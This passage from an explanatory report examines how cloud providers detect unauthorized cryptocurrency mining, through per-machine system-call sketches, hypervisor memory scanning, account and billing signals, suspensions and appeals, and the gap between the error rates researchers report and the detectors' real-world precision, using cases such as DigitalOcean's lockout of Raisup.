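In the first, the agent only counts how often the machine as a whole makes each kind of call. It keeps the counts in a Count-Min sketch, a table with d rows and w columns. For each call, the agent adds one to a single cell in each row, chosen by that row's own hash function. Different kinds of call sometimes share a cell, which can only make a count too high, so the smallest of a call's d cells gives the best estimate. The table needs w = ⌈e/ε⌉ columns and d = ⌈ln(1/δ)⌉ rows to keep the overcount below a fraction ε of all calls, except with probability δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is 272 columns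 and three rows. Much of the saving comes from counting per machine instead of per program, since Linux has only a few hundred kinds of system call.

A neural network on a central server then classifies the machine as suspicious or not, based on how the counts change over time. If the machine is suspicious, a second-stage network examines the exact sequence of calls that each program made in a recent window, such as the last 30 seconds. The whole process takes about 85 seconds.

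In the first stage, the better of two neural networks had an average recall of 95.2 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.4 percent. In the second stage, with 30-second windows, the best network recognized 93.6 percent of the recordings of XMRig-type miners and 98.4 percent of those of Sysrv, and misclassified 0.6 percent of the harmless recordings. Throttling the miners barely changed CryptoGuard's F1 score, which stayed near 98 percent whether they used an eighth or three quarters of the CPU.

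Park and colleagues used 123 samples of real mining malware, 100 of them from the Sysrv family. They trained the first-stage networks on the first 168 seconds of each run and tested them on the last 90 seconds of the same runs, so the test gives little evidence of how CryptoGuard would handle a new family. The harmless programs were two web servers, an application server and two databases, none of which resembles the rendering, simulation and AI work that makes CPU use a poor signal of mining.

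CryptoGuard's measured overhead depends on how busy the server is. Park and colleagues' main result is that it raised CPU use by 0.06 percentage points on a nearly idle machine. When they put the server programs under heavy load, CryptoGuard raised the programs' CPU use by an average of 11 percent. A customer worried about intruders might accept that, but a provider would find it hard to impose on every customer.

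Before CryptoGuard stops a suspicious program, it also tries to confirm its suspicion by checking whether the program appears in the machine's list of scheduled tasks or in the cache folders where mining malware often hides. Forty of the 123 samples used the task scheduler to restart themselves. This check works much better for detecting cryptojacking than terms-of-service mining, because a customer who mines deliberately has no need to hide a program from the machine's owner.

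### Scanning memory from the hypervisor

Google has offered a memory scanner called Virtual Machine Threat Detection since 2022. It needs no agent and is part of Security Command Center, Google's security service for cloud customers. According to Google Cloud, the hypervisor scans each enrolled virtual machine immediately after the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. The scan does not pause the machine, use any of its CPU time or need a network connection.

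To look for mining, the scanner analyzes:

- the names of the applications that are running
- the CPU use of each process (a process is a running program)
- hashes of memory pages, the small blocks into which the machine divides its memory
- the processor's hardware performance counters
- information about the machine code that the virtual machine has executed

It then applies two kinds of rule. One compares the memory hashes of running programs with those of known mining software. This finds exact copies, but a miner rebuilt with small changes can produce different hashes.

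The other kind uses YARA, a widely used format for describing patterns in files or memory. Google's example is a proof-of-work constant, one of the fixed numbers that a mining algorithm needs. A rebuilt miner usually still contains these numbers. Ordinary programs that use the same hash function contain some of them too, so a good rule has to match numbers that few programs other than miners need.

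When both kinds of rule match, Google reports a combined detection. The scanner tries to identify the process responsible, which isn't always possible, and reports at most one finding per process per day. Google classifies every mining finding as high severity.

Google lists the performance counters as an input but describes both rules as matches against the contents of memory. It does not explain in its documentation how much the counters contribute. They may help direct the scan or support a match already found. Google's product is therefore not evidence that counters alone can identify miners at the scale of a commercial cloud.

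The same service also checks the kernel for tampering, because intruders can install a rootkit, software that alters the operating system to hide other programs. A compromised operating system may give a tool a false list of running programs, but the hypervisor can examine the kernel's memory directly. At least once a day, the service copies the machine's disk and searches the copy for known malware.

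Google says the mining scan focuses on Linux and covers few Windows miners. The scan also does not support machines with Arm processors and cannot scan Confidential VMs, which encrypt the contents of their memory.

Google's documentation doesn't mention machines with GPUs or the GPUs' own memory. A GPU miner still needs a program on the CPU to load its work and communicate with the pool, and the scanner might recognize that program. But the hashing would take place on the GPU, and Google doesn't list GPU memory or counters among the inputs. This matters for any comparison with AI because large training runs do most of their computing on GPUs and similar chips.

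Google publishes no recall or false-positive rate for the scanner. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* describes a harmless program that imitates mining, which Google offers customers so they can check that the scanner is working. A positive result proves only that the scanner's rules match a program Google designed for the test.

### Agents inside the machine

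Security companies traditionally detect malware with agents installed in the virtual machine, as does CryptoGuard. AWS offers a commercial agent called GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring. Peacock, a Google product manager, argues that agents slow down the machine, require customers to install and maintain them, and give attackers another program to attack. He is promoting the alternative, detection from beneath the virtual machine, but the first two drawbacks are real. CryptoGuard, for example, has an overhead of 11 percent.

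An agent also has advantages over a memory scan. It can record activity continuously, whereas a miner that starts just after one of Google's scans can run for almost half an hour before the next. It can use the operating system to identify which process made a system call or opened a file, instead of working this out from raw memory. It can also run inside a Confidential VM, whose memory the hypervisor cannot scan.

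The main weakness of an agent inside the virtual machine is that it shares the machine with the intruder. An intruder who gains full control can disable the agent, as some mining malware does. A scan run from the hypervisor is harder to interfere with because the intruder's program has no access to the scanner and would have to change its own appearance in memory.

A customer who mines deliberately can keep either kind of detection from running instead of having to evade it. An agent depends on the customer to install it or keep it running. Google turns its scan on automatically for organizations in the premium tier of Security Command Center, but customers can turn it off for the whole organization or a single project.

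### How much of the customer's content these detectors read

CPU use is a content-agnostic signal, and so are performance counters when the hypervisor reads only the totals for a whole virtual machine. For example, a count of cache misses does not show which data the program tried to read.

Gangwal and colleagues, however, read the counters for one program at a time using a tool inside the operating system. Counts read from the hypervisor would mix the miner's activity with that of everything else on the machine, unless the hypervisor also read enough memory to separate the programs. MineGuard, which was designed for virtual machines, is therefore the better precedent for content-agnostic detection.

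A count of system calls contains none of the customer's data, but collecting it requires a program inside the virtual machine. When CryptoGuard removes a miner, it also reads the details of individual calls, including file names and locations.

Google's scanner uses rules that search the machine's memory for particular code and numbers, so it is not content-agnostic. Google says that automated systems process the data, that the service analyzes only what it needs to detect threats, and that it encrypts the data in transit. These safeguards limit what Google does with the data, but the scanner still has to search memory pages that may hold passwords, private documents or a customer's unpublished software to find the few that belong to a miner.

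Google seems to have expected customers to be wary of memory scanning. During the public preview, it ran the scan only for customers who opted in, and Peacock presented the opt-in and a promise never to process memory from Confidential VMs as ways to preserve trust. But a customer who mines deliberately can also use a Confidential VM, which leaves the provider with only the signals it can collect without reading the machine's memory.

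## Account signals, warnings and suspensions

A cloud provider records which account ordered a machine, when, and the machine's type and region, even if the machine's memory is encrypted. Customers cannot turn these records off, because the provider needs much of this information for billing. The records contain none of the customer's code or data, so signals from them are content-agnostic, and they can appear before mining starts.

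### Signals before the mining starts

In a 2023 report on cloud cryptojacking, Microsoft explained why miners' orders tend to stand out. Mining on rented CPUs or GPUs costs more than it earns, so miners profit only if someone else pays. Some abuse free trials, and others break into a paying customer's account. Microsoft considers break-ins harder to spot because the orders come from a legitimate user's account. It saw targeted organizations run up more than $300,000 in computing fees.

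An intruder's first obstacle is the quota, a limit on how many processor cores an account may run. Microsoft reviews requests for a higher quota, and some need a support ticket, so asking is risky for the intruder. Quota increases are among the first things Microsoft's investigators look for, and some came up to a month before the intruder started any machines. Intruders without permission to raise the quota use up whatever remains, often in several regions, and may leave records of failed attempts to start machines.

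Intruders order machines quickly because they have to start many before anyone notices. In one case the intruder ordered machines in one region after another and finished within three hours, repeating the pattern across several hijacked subscriptions (the units through which Azure customers rent services). The user accounts involved had never created a machine, the regions were unusual for the customer, and the customer had never used GPUs, which miners prefer. Microsoft compared the three GPUs that intruders abused most and found that the strongest mined about seven times as fast as the weakest.

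Some intruders moved the hijacked subscription into another organization's directory, which hid part of their activity from the victim's administrators. Some later records went to the new directory, so the victim could not reconstruct the whole attack from its own logs.

Nearly all of these signals are changes from a customer's past behavior. Microsoft warns that alerts on new machines and quotas depend heavily on the customer's circumstances, and it gives no error rates. A company starting its first AI project might also request a large quota, rent GPUs for the first time and choose a new region because GPUs are available there. The service used is weak evidence of what the customer is running, since some intruders launched their miners through Azure Machine Learning, which Microsoft sells for building AI models.

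The same ambiguity affects a commercial alert described in Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious heavy allocation of compute resources* (2026). The alert needs only the audit logs of AWS, Azure or Google Cloud and has a training period of 30 days. It is raised when an identity (a user or program with its own permissions) creates unusually heavy machines, which have many processor cores or a GPU. The alert's full name ends in "possible mining activity", but heavy machines are only a reason to suspect mining. Palo Alto Networks tells the customer to check whether the identity had a legitimate reason to create the machines and whether someone has taken over the identity.

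### Ten minutes from login to mining

Account signals don't always give much warning. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes attacks that began on November 2, 2025, in which an intruder used stolen credentials with near-administrator privileges. Miners were running within ten minutes of the first access. The campaign was still under way in December, when The Hacker News (2025) reported AWS's findings.

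The intruder began by looking up the account's quotas and sending trial orders, which check whether an identity has permission to start a machine but don't start it. AWS advises customers who rarely use trial orders to treat them as an early warning. The intruder then set up 14 groups of virtual machines, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999, for a total of 280 machines at first and nearly 14,000 at the limit. The account's quota would normally stop the expansion much earlier. The intruder configured some groups to use GPU and machine-learning hardware and others to use ordinary servers. The intruder also created dozens of clusters on AWS's container service, which runs packaged programs, and used up the remaining quota by ordering machines directly.

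GuardDuty detected the stolen credentials because the intruder used them from an unusual network and location and sent commands unusual for the accounts. It also detected contact with mining domains, and a newer feature combined these signals into a single critical alert. AWS's engineers recognized the campaign when they found similar techniques in several customers' accounts, a comparison that a single customer could not have made.

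AWS calls the detection highly effective and says it alerted customers quickly, but it doesn't report how many accounts the intruder entered, how many attacks GuardDuty missed or how long the alerts took. The miners were running after ten minutes, so an alert about the stolen credentials could prevent the mining only if a person or an automatic rule responded almost immediately.

### Sign-ups and payments

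A miner's new account has no usage history to compare against, so the provider can instead look at how the account was opened and who is paying for it. According to Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*, Google suspends projects (the units in which customers group their machines and data) when its systems detect that someone is creating several accounts or projects to get around the free quotas. Google also considers the types of resources that most legitimate customers use, the customer's usage history and the typical behavior of malicious projects.

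Google scrutinizes mining partly because of payment fraud. In *Violation of our Free Terms of Service by mining cryptocurrency from VM*, Kumar (2021) posted a suspension notice in which Google described mining as "often an indication of the use of fraudulent accounts and payment instruments" and said it required verification from anyone who wanted to mine.

DigitalOcean's *An update on last week's customer shutdown incident* (June 2019) describes how the cloud provider combined such signals. Its automated service looked for high processor load and suspicious patterns in the creation of new machines, then considered the account's payment history and compared its current rate of spending with the total it had paid. By this measure, an account that has paid $50 in total and now spends $500 a month is a much greater risk than one that has paid $50,000. The comparison protects the provider against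 unpaid bills, but it also makes an honest new customer who is growing fast look fraudulent.

### When the alert goes to the customer

When a security product such as GuardDuty raises an alert, the customer who turned on the product receives it and decides what to do. AWS's report on the 2025 campaign covers alerts and advice to customers and does not mention suspensions. AWS considers the attacks part of the customer's share of security responsibilities, because the intruder used valid credentials and did not exploit a flaw in AWS's services.

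The customer has to find the unauthorized machines, delete them and replace the stolen credentials. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* recommends that security staff monitor their alerts continuously, because attackers often start at night, on weekends or on holidays. AWS suggests automatic workflows that respond as soon as GuardDuty finds mining. The 2025 intruder made automatic responses harder by turning on a setting that protects machines against accidental deletion. Customers had to turn it off before they could delete the machines, and an automatic script might not have done so.

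The bill keeps growing until the customer acts. Google Cloud says it investigates reports of unauthorized charges, but that customers are financially responsible for charges that result from "improperly secured resources". That probably includes cases where an employee published a password or key by mistake.

### When the provider warns or suspends the account

The provider also enforces its own terms, which apply to account holders who mine deliberately too. When Google's automated systems flag a project, Google emails its owner to explain the problem and how to fix it. The owner fixes it and submits an appeal, which Google staff review within two business days. An owner who doesn't respond in time may lose the project.

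Google need not give a suspected miner the usual 24 hours to correct a breach, and it may also skip the warning if a violation creates a security emergency. The deadlines seem to have varied in practice. In *VM Suspended for mining cryptocurrency* (2018), a customer on Google's discussion forum reported that Google had reinstated a suspended project and allowed 48 hours to resolve the issue.

Suspension shuts down everything running in the project and locks the owner out, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. After nine months, Google marks the project for deletion, which takes about 30 more days. Some stored files are deleted much sooner. Google can also suspend a billing account for missed payments or suspected fraud, which stops every project the account pays for. The owner may then have to submit documents or enter a verification code.

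Customers who appeal must explain what caused the problem, what they did to fix it, whether they acted intentionally and whether an intruder had compromised the project. Google tells them that its reviewers don't need to see the exact code, so the reviewers rely on the customer's explanation to confirm or overturn the alarm. A victim of cryptojacking can describe the miner it found and removed, but a customer who was never mining must persuade the reviewer that an unusual workload is legitimate.

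### Suspensions by mistake

Google says that in extremely rare instances its algorithms flag a customer's intentional, legitimate behavior as malicious, but it gives no figures. The best-documented mistake comes from DigitalOcean, which twice shut down Raisup, a two-person AI startup, in May 2019 and then published a timeline.

Raisup started ten virtual machines within a short time and ran them all at nearly full load. About an hour and forty minutes later, DigitalOcean's mining detector locked the account and shut down the machines. The Register's *DigitalOcean drowned my startup!* (2019) reports that Raisup's technology chief, Nicolas Beauvais, said the machines had been running a script the company used periodically to make its data easier to process.

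Payment history was one of DigitalOcean's main safeguards against locking out good customers. It did not apply to Raisup, which had no clear payment history because it had been using promotional or other credit.

Beauvais answered the automatic support ticket within 13 minutes, but DigitalOcean took 12 hours to unlock the account. The employee who unlocked it forgot to mark it as approved for heavy processor use. Three hours after Raisup turned its machines back on, the detector locked the account again. A second employee reviewed the appeal 29 hours later and permanently refused access, partly because Raisup shared a login key with an older account. DigitalOcean reversed the decision less than four hours later, after Beauvais complained on Twitter. Raisup was locked out for about 46 hours in total. It lost the progress records its data-processing job kept in memory, though DigitalOcean said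 it had not destroyed the company's resources.

The detector had correctly measured a heavy load on new machines, but the human review that should have corrected the false alarm failed twice. DigitalOcean noted that most appeals come from genuine offenders, which may help explain why the second reviewer was so ready to refuse. It said the changes it was considering included a second reviewer and a written reason for every final refusal, and manual review before shutting down any account more than 90 days old.

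A long payment history may not prevent a wrongful suspension. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications. Google lifted the suspension within nine minutes, but Railway's service was down for about eight hours, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026). TechRadar also cited a report that Railway spent eight figures a year with Google. In Railway's *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) called the suspension incorrect and noted that Google's internal review was still pending.

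The link to mining is less certain in this case. An unnamed source told TechRadar that Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway disputes the warning. Birchtree's *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours* (2026) quotes Railway's explanation that the suspension was part of an automated action across many accounts, with no individual contact beforehand. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage.

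Other allegations come only from customers' posts on Google's forums. In *I am not mining Crypto.... my livelihood is at stake*, B3stats reported losing a project after running a statistical analysis on eight machines. In *Google Cloud Platform project suspended*, the operator of a database server wrote that Google had not replied for more than five days. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the developer of a web application complained of losing access even to the project's logs. Without the logs, an owner would struggle to find out whether an intruder had been mining.

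Nobody outside Google can verify these complaints, and some of the customers may have had a miner on their machines without knowing it. The complaints can't be used to estimate how often Google suspends customers by mistake.

### Google's Cryptomining Protection Program

Google also offers to reimburse customers for the other kind of error, missed mining. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* currently limits reimbursement to $1 million in mining costs in any 12-month period. Google pays only if it has failed to detect an attack and notify the customer, and it pays in credits, which have no cash value and expire after a year.

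The program covers only Linux virtual machines that Google's memory scanner supports. It excludes Windows machines, Confidential VMs, and container services such as Google's Kubernetes and Cloud Run. If an intruder split the work between virtual machines and containers, as in the 2025 AWS campaign, the victim would be only partly covered. The program also excludes mining by the customer, so it doesn't apply to customers who mine in violation of the terms of service.

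To qualify, a customer must buy the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center for its whole organization, run two detection services on every project and name security contacts who monitor their email. The customer must submit its claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, so a victim who learns of the mining from a monthly bill may be too late. It must also provide evidence of the attack and, if Google asks, share material such as the mining program, after removing anything sensitive. Google uses this material, which comes from confirmed attacks that its detectors missed, to improve those detectors.

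The terms count any of several alerts as a notification, including those for a leaked credential, access through an anonymizing network or activity by a dormant account, and Google's obligation ends once it has sent one. If Google warns a customer about a leaked key and the customer ignores it, Google owes nothing for later mining, even if its scanner never detects the miner. If the alert comes late, the customer can claim only the costs up to that point.

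With these limits, Google could afford the offer even if its scanner missed many attacks. Suppose one customer in a hundred were attacked each year, the average attack cost $50,000 and Google missed one attack in five. Payouts would average $100 per customer per year, which a paid security service could easily cover. Missing one attack in five means a recall of 80 percent, well below the figures that researchers report for their own detectors.

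The program provides even less evidence about false alarms, because Google pays nothing for them. A detector that flagged every machine would never miss an attack, so Google would never owe any credits. DigitalOcean's mistake with Raisup was a false alarm, so a guarantee like Google's would not have covered it.

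## Error rates in tests and in use

Google's reimbursement terms limit what it pays when its scanner misses a miner, but they don't include the scanner's miss rate. Researchers publish error rates for almost every detector they build, and many report accuracy above 95 percent.

### What the providers disclose

Neither Google Cloud's documentation of the memory scanner nor Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud cryptojacking gives a false-positive rate or a miss rate.

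*Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (AWS, 2021) reports that an upgrade to the alerts for suspicious user behavior cut their number by over 50 percent compared with anomaly detection alone, while covering three times as many AWS services. This leaves fewer alerts to review, but the reduction is not an error rate, because the number of alerts would also fall if the new model missed real attacks. The figure also covers account activity in general, not mining specifically.

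Customers who want to know GuardDuty's false positive rate have to ask others. A customer complained in *GuardDuty False Positive Rates*, a question on AWS's forum, that simple domain name lookups set off alarms about attackers' servers and that some of the threat lists were out of date. The only reply suggested marking addresses as trusted and suppressing unwanted alarms.

It is unclear whether Oracle or Alibaba has published an error rate for detecting mining, or whether the other three have elsewhere. A provider would also have to decide what counts as an error, since a GuardDuty alarm can be accurate even when the machine is only running a wallet rather than mining.

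Researchers' figures are easier to find but hard to compare. Tekiner and colleagues found 27 papers that proposed ways to detect cryptojacking. Few reported when their data was collected, and most left out whether the detector worked live or on recordings. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, found no public dataset of mining recorded in a cloud. Research teams therefore assemble their own test data, and 99 percent on one team's data may be a weaker result than 95 percent on another's.

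### From error rates to precision

Even a correct error rate doesn't tell a provider how far to trust an alarm. Among N machines with a base rate b, a detector with recall r and false-positive rate f raises rbN real alarms and f(1 − b)N false ones. N cancels out, which leaves the formula for precision:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a cloud provider has one million machines, 1,000 of which are mining. If its detector has a recall of 99.7 percent, the rate reported for MineGuard, it finds 997 of the miners. The number of false alarms depends on what share of the other 999,000 machines it flags.

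| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 997 | 21,978 | about 4% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 999 | about 50% |
| 0.011% | 997 | 110 | about 90% |

The first two rates come from MineShark, whose retrained model had a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent offline but raised alarms on 2.2 percent of live traffic. MineShark classified network traffic, not machines, so the example only illustrates how much such a gap matters. A provider that relied on the offline rate would expect half its alarms to be real, but only about one in 23 would be.

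The ratio of real to false alarms is (r/f) × (b/(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the fraction of machines that are mining. With 99.7 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a machine that is mining is 997 times as likely to set off the alarm as one that isn't. But if one machine in 1,000 is mining, the others are 999 times as common, so only about half of the alarms are real. Recall has much less influence. If the detector found only 80 percent of the miners, precision would fall from 50 to 44 percent. A paper that reports a very high detection rate but gives little information about false alarms omits the more important figure here.

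The base rate of one in a thousand is also a guess. *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* (Holz, Perino and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of browser mining, in which a website uses its visitors' processors to mine. The studies' estimates of the share of websites that do this ranged from 0.01 to 0.87 percent. Some studies examined only each site's landing page, others followed its internal links, and two also counted links to external sites. With a recall of 99.7 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, precision would be 9 percent at the lowest estimate and 90 percent at the highest. Clouds have a different base rate from websites, but a provider that doesn't know its own base rate could be wrong by just as much.

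### Balanced test sets

Many tests hide this problem by using equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. Zhou and colleagues balanced their malware tests this way so that a classifier could not score well by always choosing the more common class. That is a sound reason, but precision measured on a balanced set applies only where half of all programs are malware.

Zhou and colleagues calculated that a detector with a precision of 80 percent would wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 program files in a new Windows 7 installation. Precision alone doesn't determine that number, because it measures errors among the flagged files, not among the harmless ones. But recall was also close to 80 percent for their better classifiers, which implies a false-positive rate of about 20 percent on a balanced set, so the estimate is reasonable.

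Chakravorty and Elsayed instead kept the natural imbalance in one of their two test sets, which had 104,381 normal records and 3,005 attack records. The records were of traffic between household and other smart devices, used as a stand-in for cloud data, and the attacks may not have included any mining. The five classifiers based on decision trees had weighted F1 scores of about 97 percent, but this measure weights each class by its size, so the normal records dominated it. The F1 score for attacks alone was 59 percent. The classifiers missed only 101 attacks but raised more than 3,900 false alarms, so their precision was 43 percent.

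Attacks made up 2.8 percent of the records in that test set. If they made up 0.1 percent and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 2.5 percent.

By contrast, a sixth classifier raised only 17 false alarms but missed 828 attacks. It labeled each record according to the five most similar records in its training data. Chakravorty and Elsayed consider missed attacks worse than false alarms because a missed miner keeps running. A provider might disagree if each alarm leads to a suspension. If one record in a thousand were an attack, this classifier's precision would still be about 82 percent.

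### Too few kinds of innocent program

A false-positive rate also depends on which non-mining programs the researchers test. The tests of CryptoGuard and of Gangwal and colleagues' counter signatures included only a few such programs, whereas cloud customers run many more kinds of software, including programs written for a single company.

*Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) tested earlier detectors of browser mining on harmless programs that the detectors' developers had not chosen. These were real web applications that use WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run demanding code quickly. One detector, Minesweeper, cleared only 3.4 percent of them and flagged the rest as miners. Three versions of another, WASim, cleared 90 to 100 percent of them but also classified most of the miners as harmless.

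The paper's own method compares a program's data flow with that of known miners. It raised no false alarms at the chosen threshold, although the harmless programs scored as highly similar to one Monero miner because that miner's data flow is so simple. The researchers suggest setting a different threshold for each miner. This would probably help, but thresholds adjusted to one set of harmless programs need testing on another.

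### Test data that resembles the training data

A classifier trained and tested on recordings of the same program, as in Gangwal and colleagues' experiment, may simply recognize the program.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their data into training and test sets in two ways. The first split divided the recordings at random, so the same program could appear in both sets. The second kept all recordings of a program together, so the classifiers were tested only on programs they had not been trained on. The neural network's F1 score fell from 79 percent with the first split to 36 percent with the second, while the other five classifiers lost three to five points.

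The sharp drop in the neural network's score was largely due to chance. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times, its average score was about 74 percent with either split, and the other averages barely changed. Scores varied more between repetitions when the test programs had not appeared in the training data. Overlap between training and test programs thus explains only a small part of the good results in earlier work on malware, at least with classifiers and data like these.

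Entirely new kinds of attack are a harder test. Chakravorty and Elsayed's second dataset, NSL-KDD, is an old collection of network intrusions whose official test set includes types of attack missing from the training data. The six classifiers were more than 99.5 percent accurate when tested on a random split of the training data, but only 77 to 80 percent accurate on the official test set. The best of them missed all 293 attacks in one new family. It also missed all 1,231 password-guessing attacks, which appeared only 53 times in the training data, so the drop was due to rare attacks as well as new ones. A mining detector would face a similar test whenever a currency adopts a new algorithm, as Monero did.

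A classifier can also score well because of how the test data happened to be recorded. In the smart-device data, the attacks were recorded in consecutive blocks of time, so the timestamp alone was nearly enough to identify them. One classifier's F1 score for attacks was 99.9 percent with all the fields, 90 percent without the timestamp, and 59 percent with only the five fields that Chakravorty and Elsayed considered genuine behavior. Something similar could happen in a mining test if researchers recorded all the miners on one server and all the harmless programs on another.

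### The reliability of performance counters

Hardware performance counters add measurement error to these problems. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 41 security papers that relied on the counters. Only four acknowledged that the same program can produce different counts in different runs, and none tried to correct for the error. In fields such as performance analysis and high-performance computing, where people use the counters in ways closer to their original purpose, more than 45 percent of the papers reviewed advised against using them.

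Das and colleagues ran small programs whose correct counts they could work out by hand. One used a repeat instruction to write to memory a million times, and the processor counted 253 instructions. It also counted 246 branches (points where a program may jump to another instruction), although the program contained none. In other tests the processor counted slightly too many instructions, and the excess matched the number of page faults, which are interruptions in which the operating system supplies a program with memory.

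The counters also don't record which program caused an event. An operating system switches between programs many times a second, so monitoring software must save and restore the counts at every switch. Many of the detectors that Das and colleagues examined didn't do this. One malware sample went through 11,735 switches in a minute, and the researchers estimated that the switches left about 15 percent of its data contaminated or incomplete. Saving the counts properly raised the average F1 score for identifying malware families by about eight percentage points, but the gain for separating malware from harmless programs was only from 87 to 89 percent.

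They also rebuilt a published detector for return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of a program's own code. On a busy machine, it raised 79 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. In a related test, the detector's recall fell from 19 percent to zero when it read the counters six times as often, because each reading interrupts the processor and disturbs the count. Das and colleagues concluded that counters are "too fragile to be used as the sole source of features" for the kinds of detection they studied. They also showed that an attacker can distort the counts.

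*A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023), which examines the counters as a defense against processor cache attacks, repeats the objections about varying counts and contamination. Virtualization in a cloud adds more noise, which MineGuard's developers had to allow for.

The objections to using counters to find malware apply less strongly to finding miners. Das and colleagues point out that malware detectors depend on small differences, so a variation of 1 to 5 percent in a count can ruin their results. Lachtar and colleagues found, by counting instructions, that hashing differs from ordinary programs by much more. But detectors that use ordinary counters must rely on less specific events, and Das and colleagues recommend checking any such result on several processor designs.

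### How one vendor tuned its classifier

Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, has described how it built and adjusted a detector for cryptocurrency mining in customers' containers. The company is describing its own product and gives no precision or recall figures. Its account is useful mainly for showing the problems Sysdig had to solve before customers could use the detector.

An agent records what each process does, such as its system calls, network connections and the files it opens. Sysdig summarizes these events over an interval such as ten minutes, and a classifier estimates the probability that the process is a miner. The examples of mining came from public software repositories and from a honeypot, a decoy system that attackers had broken into. Harmless examples were harder to collect because the range of legitimate processes is, in Sysdig's words, "virtually infinite". Sysdig tried to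 choose measurements that describe miners closely and depend as little as possible on which other programs were in the data.

Sysdig kept all recordings of a program on the same side of each split between training and test data, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. It prioritized precision over recall because too many false alarms would make it harder for customers' security staff to sort through their alerts. Customers can also change the detector's probability threshold for raising an alarm, so two customers running identical software may have different error rates. This is another reason a single published error rate would be hard to interpret.

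Before replacing a model, Sysdig runs the new one silently alongside it on live data and switches only if the new one performs better. It also monitors for drift, a gradual change in customers' programs or in miners that makes the training data outdated.

On November 11, 2022, the detector gave a process an 81 percent probability of being a miner. Ordinary miners usually scored above 96 percent. The process had the name of a routine part of the Linux kernel, and the detector had never flagged a process with that name, so Sysdig's staff checked whether it was a false alarm. They found that it was a miner, which VirusTotal already listed as one. A customer who had raised the threshold to 90 percent to reduce false alarms would have missed it.

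### How confirmation improves precision

Sysdig's staff settled that case by examining the process and checking its reputation. A second check like this can make a detector with poor precision usable if it relies on different evidence. If both checks respond to high processor use, the same rendering job will trigger a false alarm from both.

MineShark's automatic filter removed over 99.3 percent of its false alarms. If the invented provider had a filter that removed 99.3 percent of false alarms but also wrongly dismissed one in twenty of the real miners detected, then at a false-positive rate of 2.2 percent before filtering, false alarms would fall from 21,978 to about 154 and correct alarms from 997 to about 947. Precision would rise from 4 to 86 percent, while overall recall would fall from 99.7 to 94.7 percent.

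The check has to take little staff time. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 22,975 original alarms, one pass over the provider's machines would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. An automatic check leaves about 1,100 alarms, which would take less than five weeks of full-time work to review. Reviewers also make mistakes, as DigitalOcean's second lockout of Raisup showed.

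*CryptoCatch* (2026) describes a detector that, like MineShark, classifies network traffic by its pattern and then probes the suspected pool. Its probes imitate the opening messages of several versions of Stratum, including those for Bitcoin, Ethereum and Monero. The classifier has an F1 score of 99 percent, and the researchers say that probing reduced false positives to below 5 percent, compared with "industry averages of around 30%". They probably mean the share of alarms that are false, because a detector that flagged 30 percent of all innocent connections would be useless. If so, the detector's precision is above 95 percent, compared with an industry average of about 70 percent. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from probing.

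### Why nobody can count missed mining

Checking the machines that a detector flags can identify false alarms but does not reveal the miners it missed, because the provider has no reason to examine the machines it did not flag.

Inspecting a random sample of unflagged machines would reveal little about how many miners a detector misses. At the invented provider, a recall of 99.7 percent leaves three miners among about 998,000 unflagged machines. A recall of 80 percent leaves 200, or about one in 5,000. If staff thoroughly inspected 1,000 unflagged machines, they would probably find no miners in either case, though at 80 percent recall they would find at least one about one time in five.

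A second detector can show that the first missed some miners, as MineShark did when it found mining pools that its university's commercial systems had missed. This gives only a minimum number of misses, because both systems may miss the same miners. Holz and colleagues acknowledge that their method, based on 78 samples of mining code and several public blocklists, could find only known miners and close variants. They considered this acceptable because most browser miners at the time were closely related.

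A provider can also run test miners on its own machines and count how many the detector finds. This measures recall for the kinds of miner the provider thought to test, which may not include the ones intruders use.

The remaining evidence comes from people who notice mining themselves. A victim of cryptojacking may report an unexpected bill, and Google's reimbursement program gives some customers a reason to do so. When an account holder mines deliberately, there is no victim to complain, and the provider may never notice a miner who pays the bill.

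## How miners evaded detection and what it cost them

Some of the miners that providers miss are hiding on purpose. A miner can conceal which pool it contacts, what its messages contain, which program is running, how hard the processor is working or which account ordered the machine. Some of these disguises cost almost nothing, but others lower the miner's income by reducing the number of hashes it computes.

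### The attacks on Ray clusters

Two campaigns against organizations that run AI software used many of these disguises. The victims used Ray, an open-source framework that divides a computing job among a cluster of machines. Ray's developer, Anyscale, designed it for closed networks, so Ray runs any job that reaches its control panel without checking who sent it. Many users left the panel open to the internet, which let strangers run programs on their machines. Anyscale considers the lack of a sender check a feature, so the public record of the vulnerability is labeled "disputed", and many security scanners ignore disputed entries.

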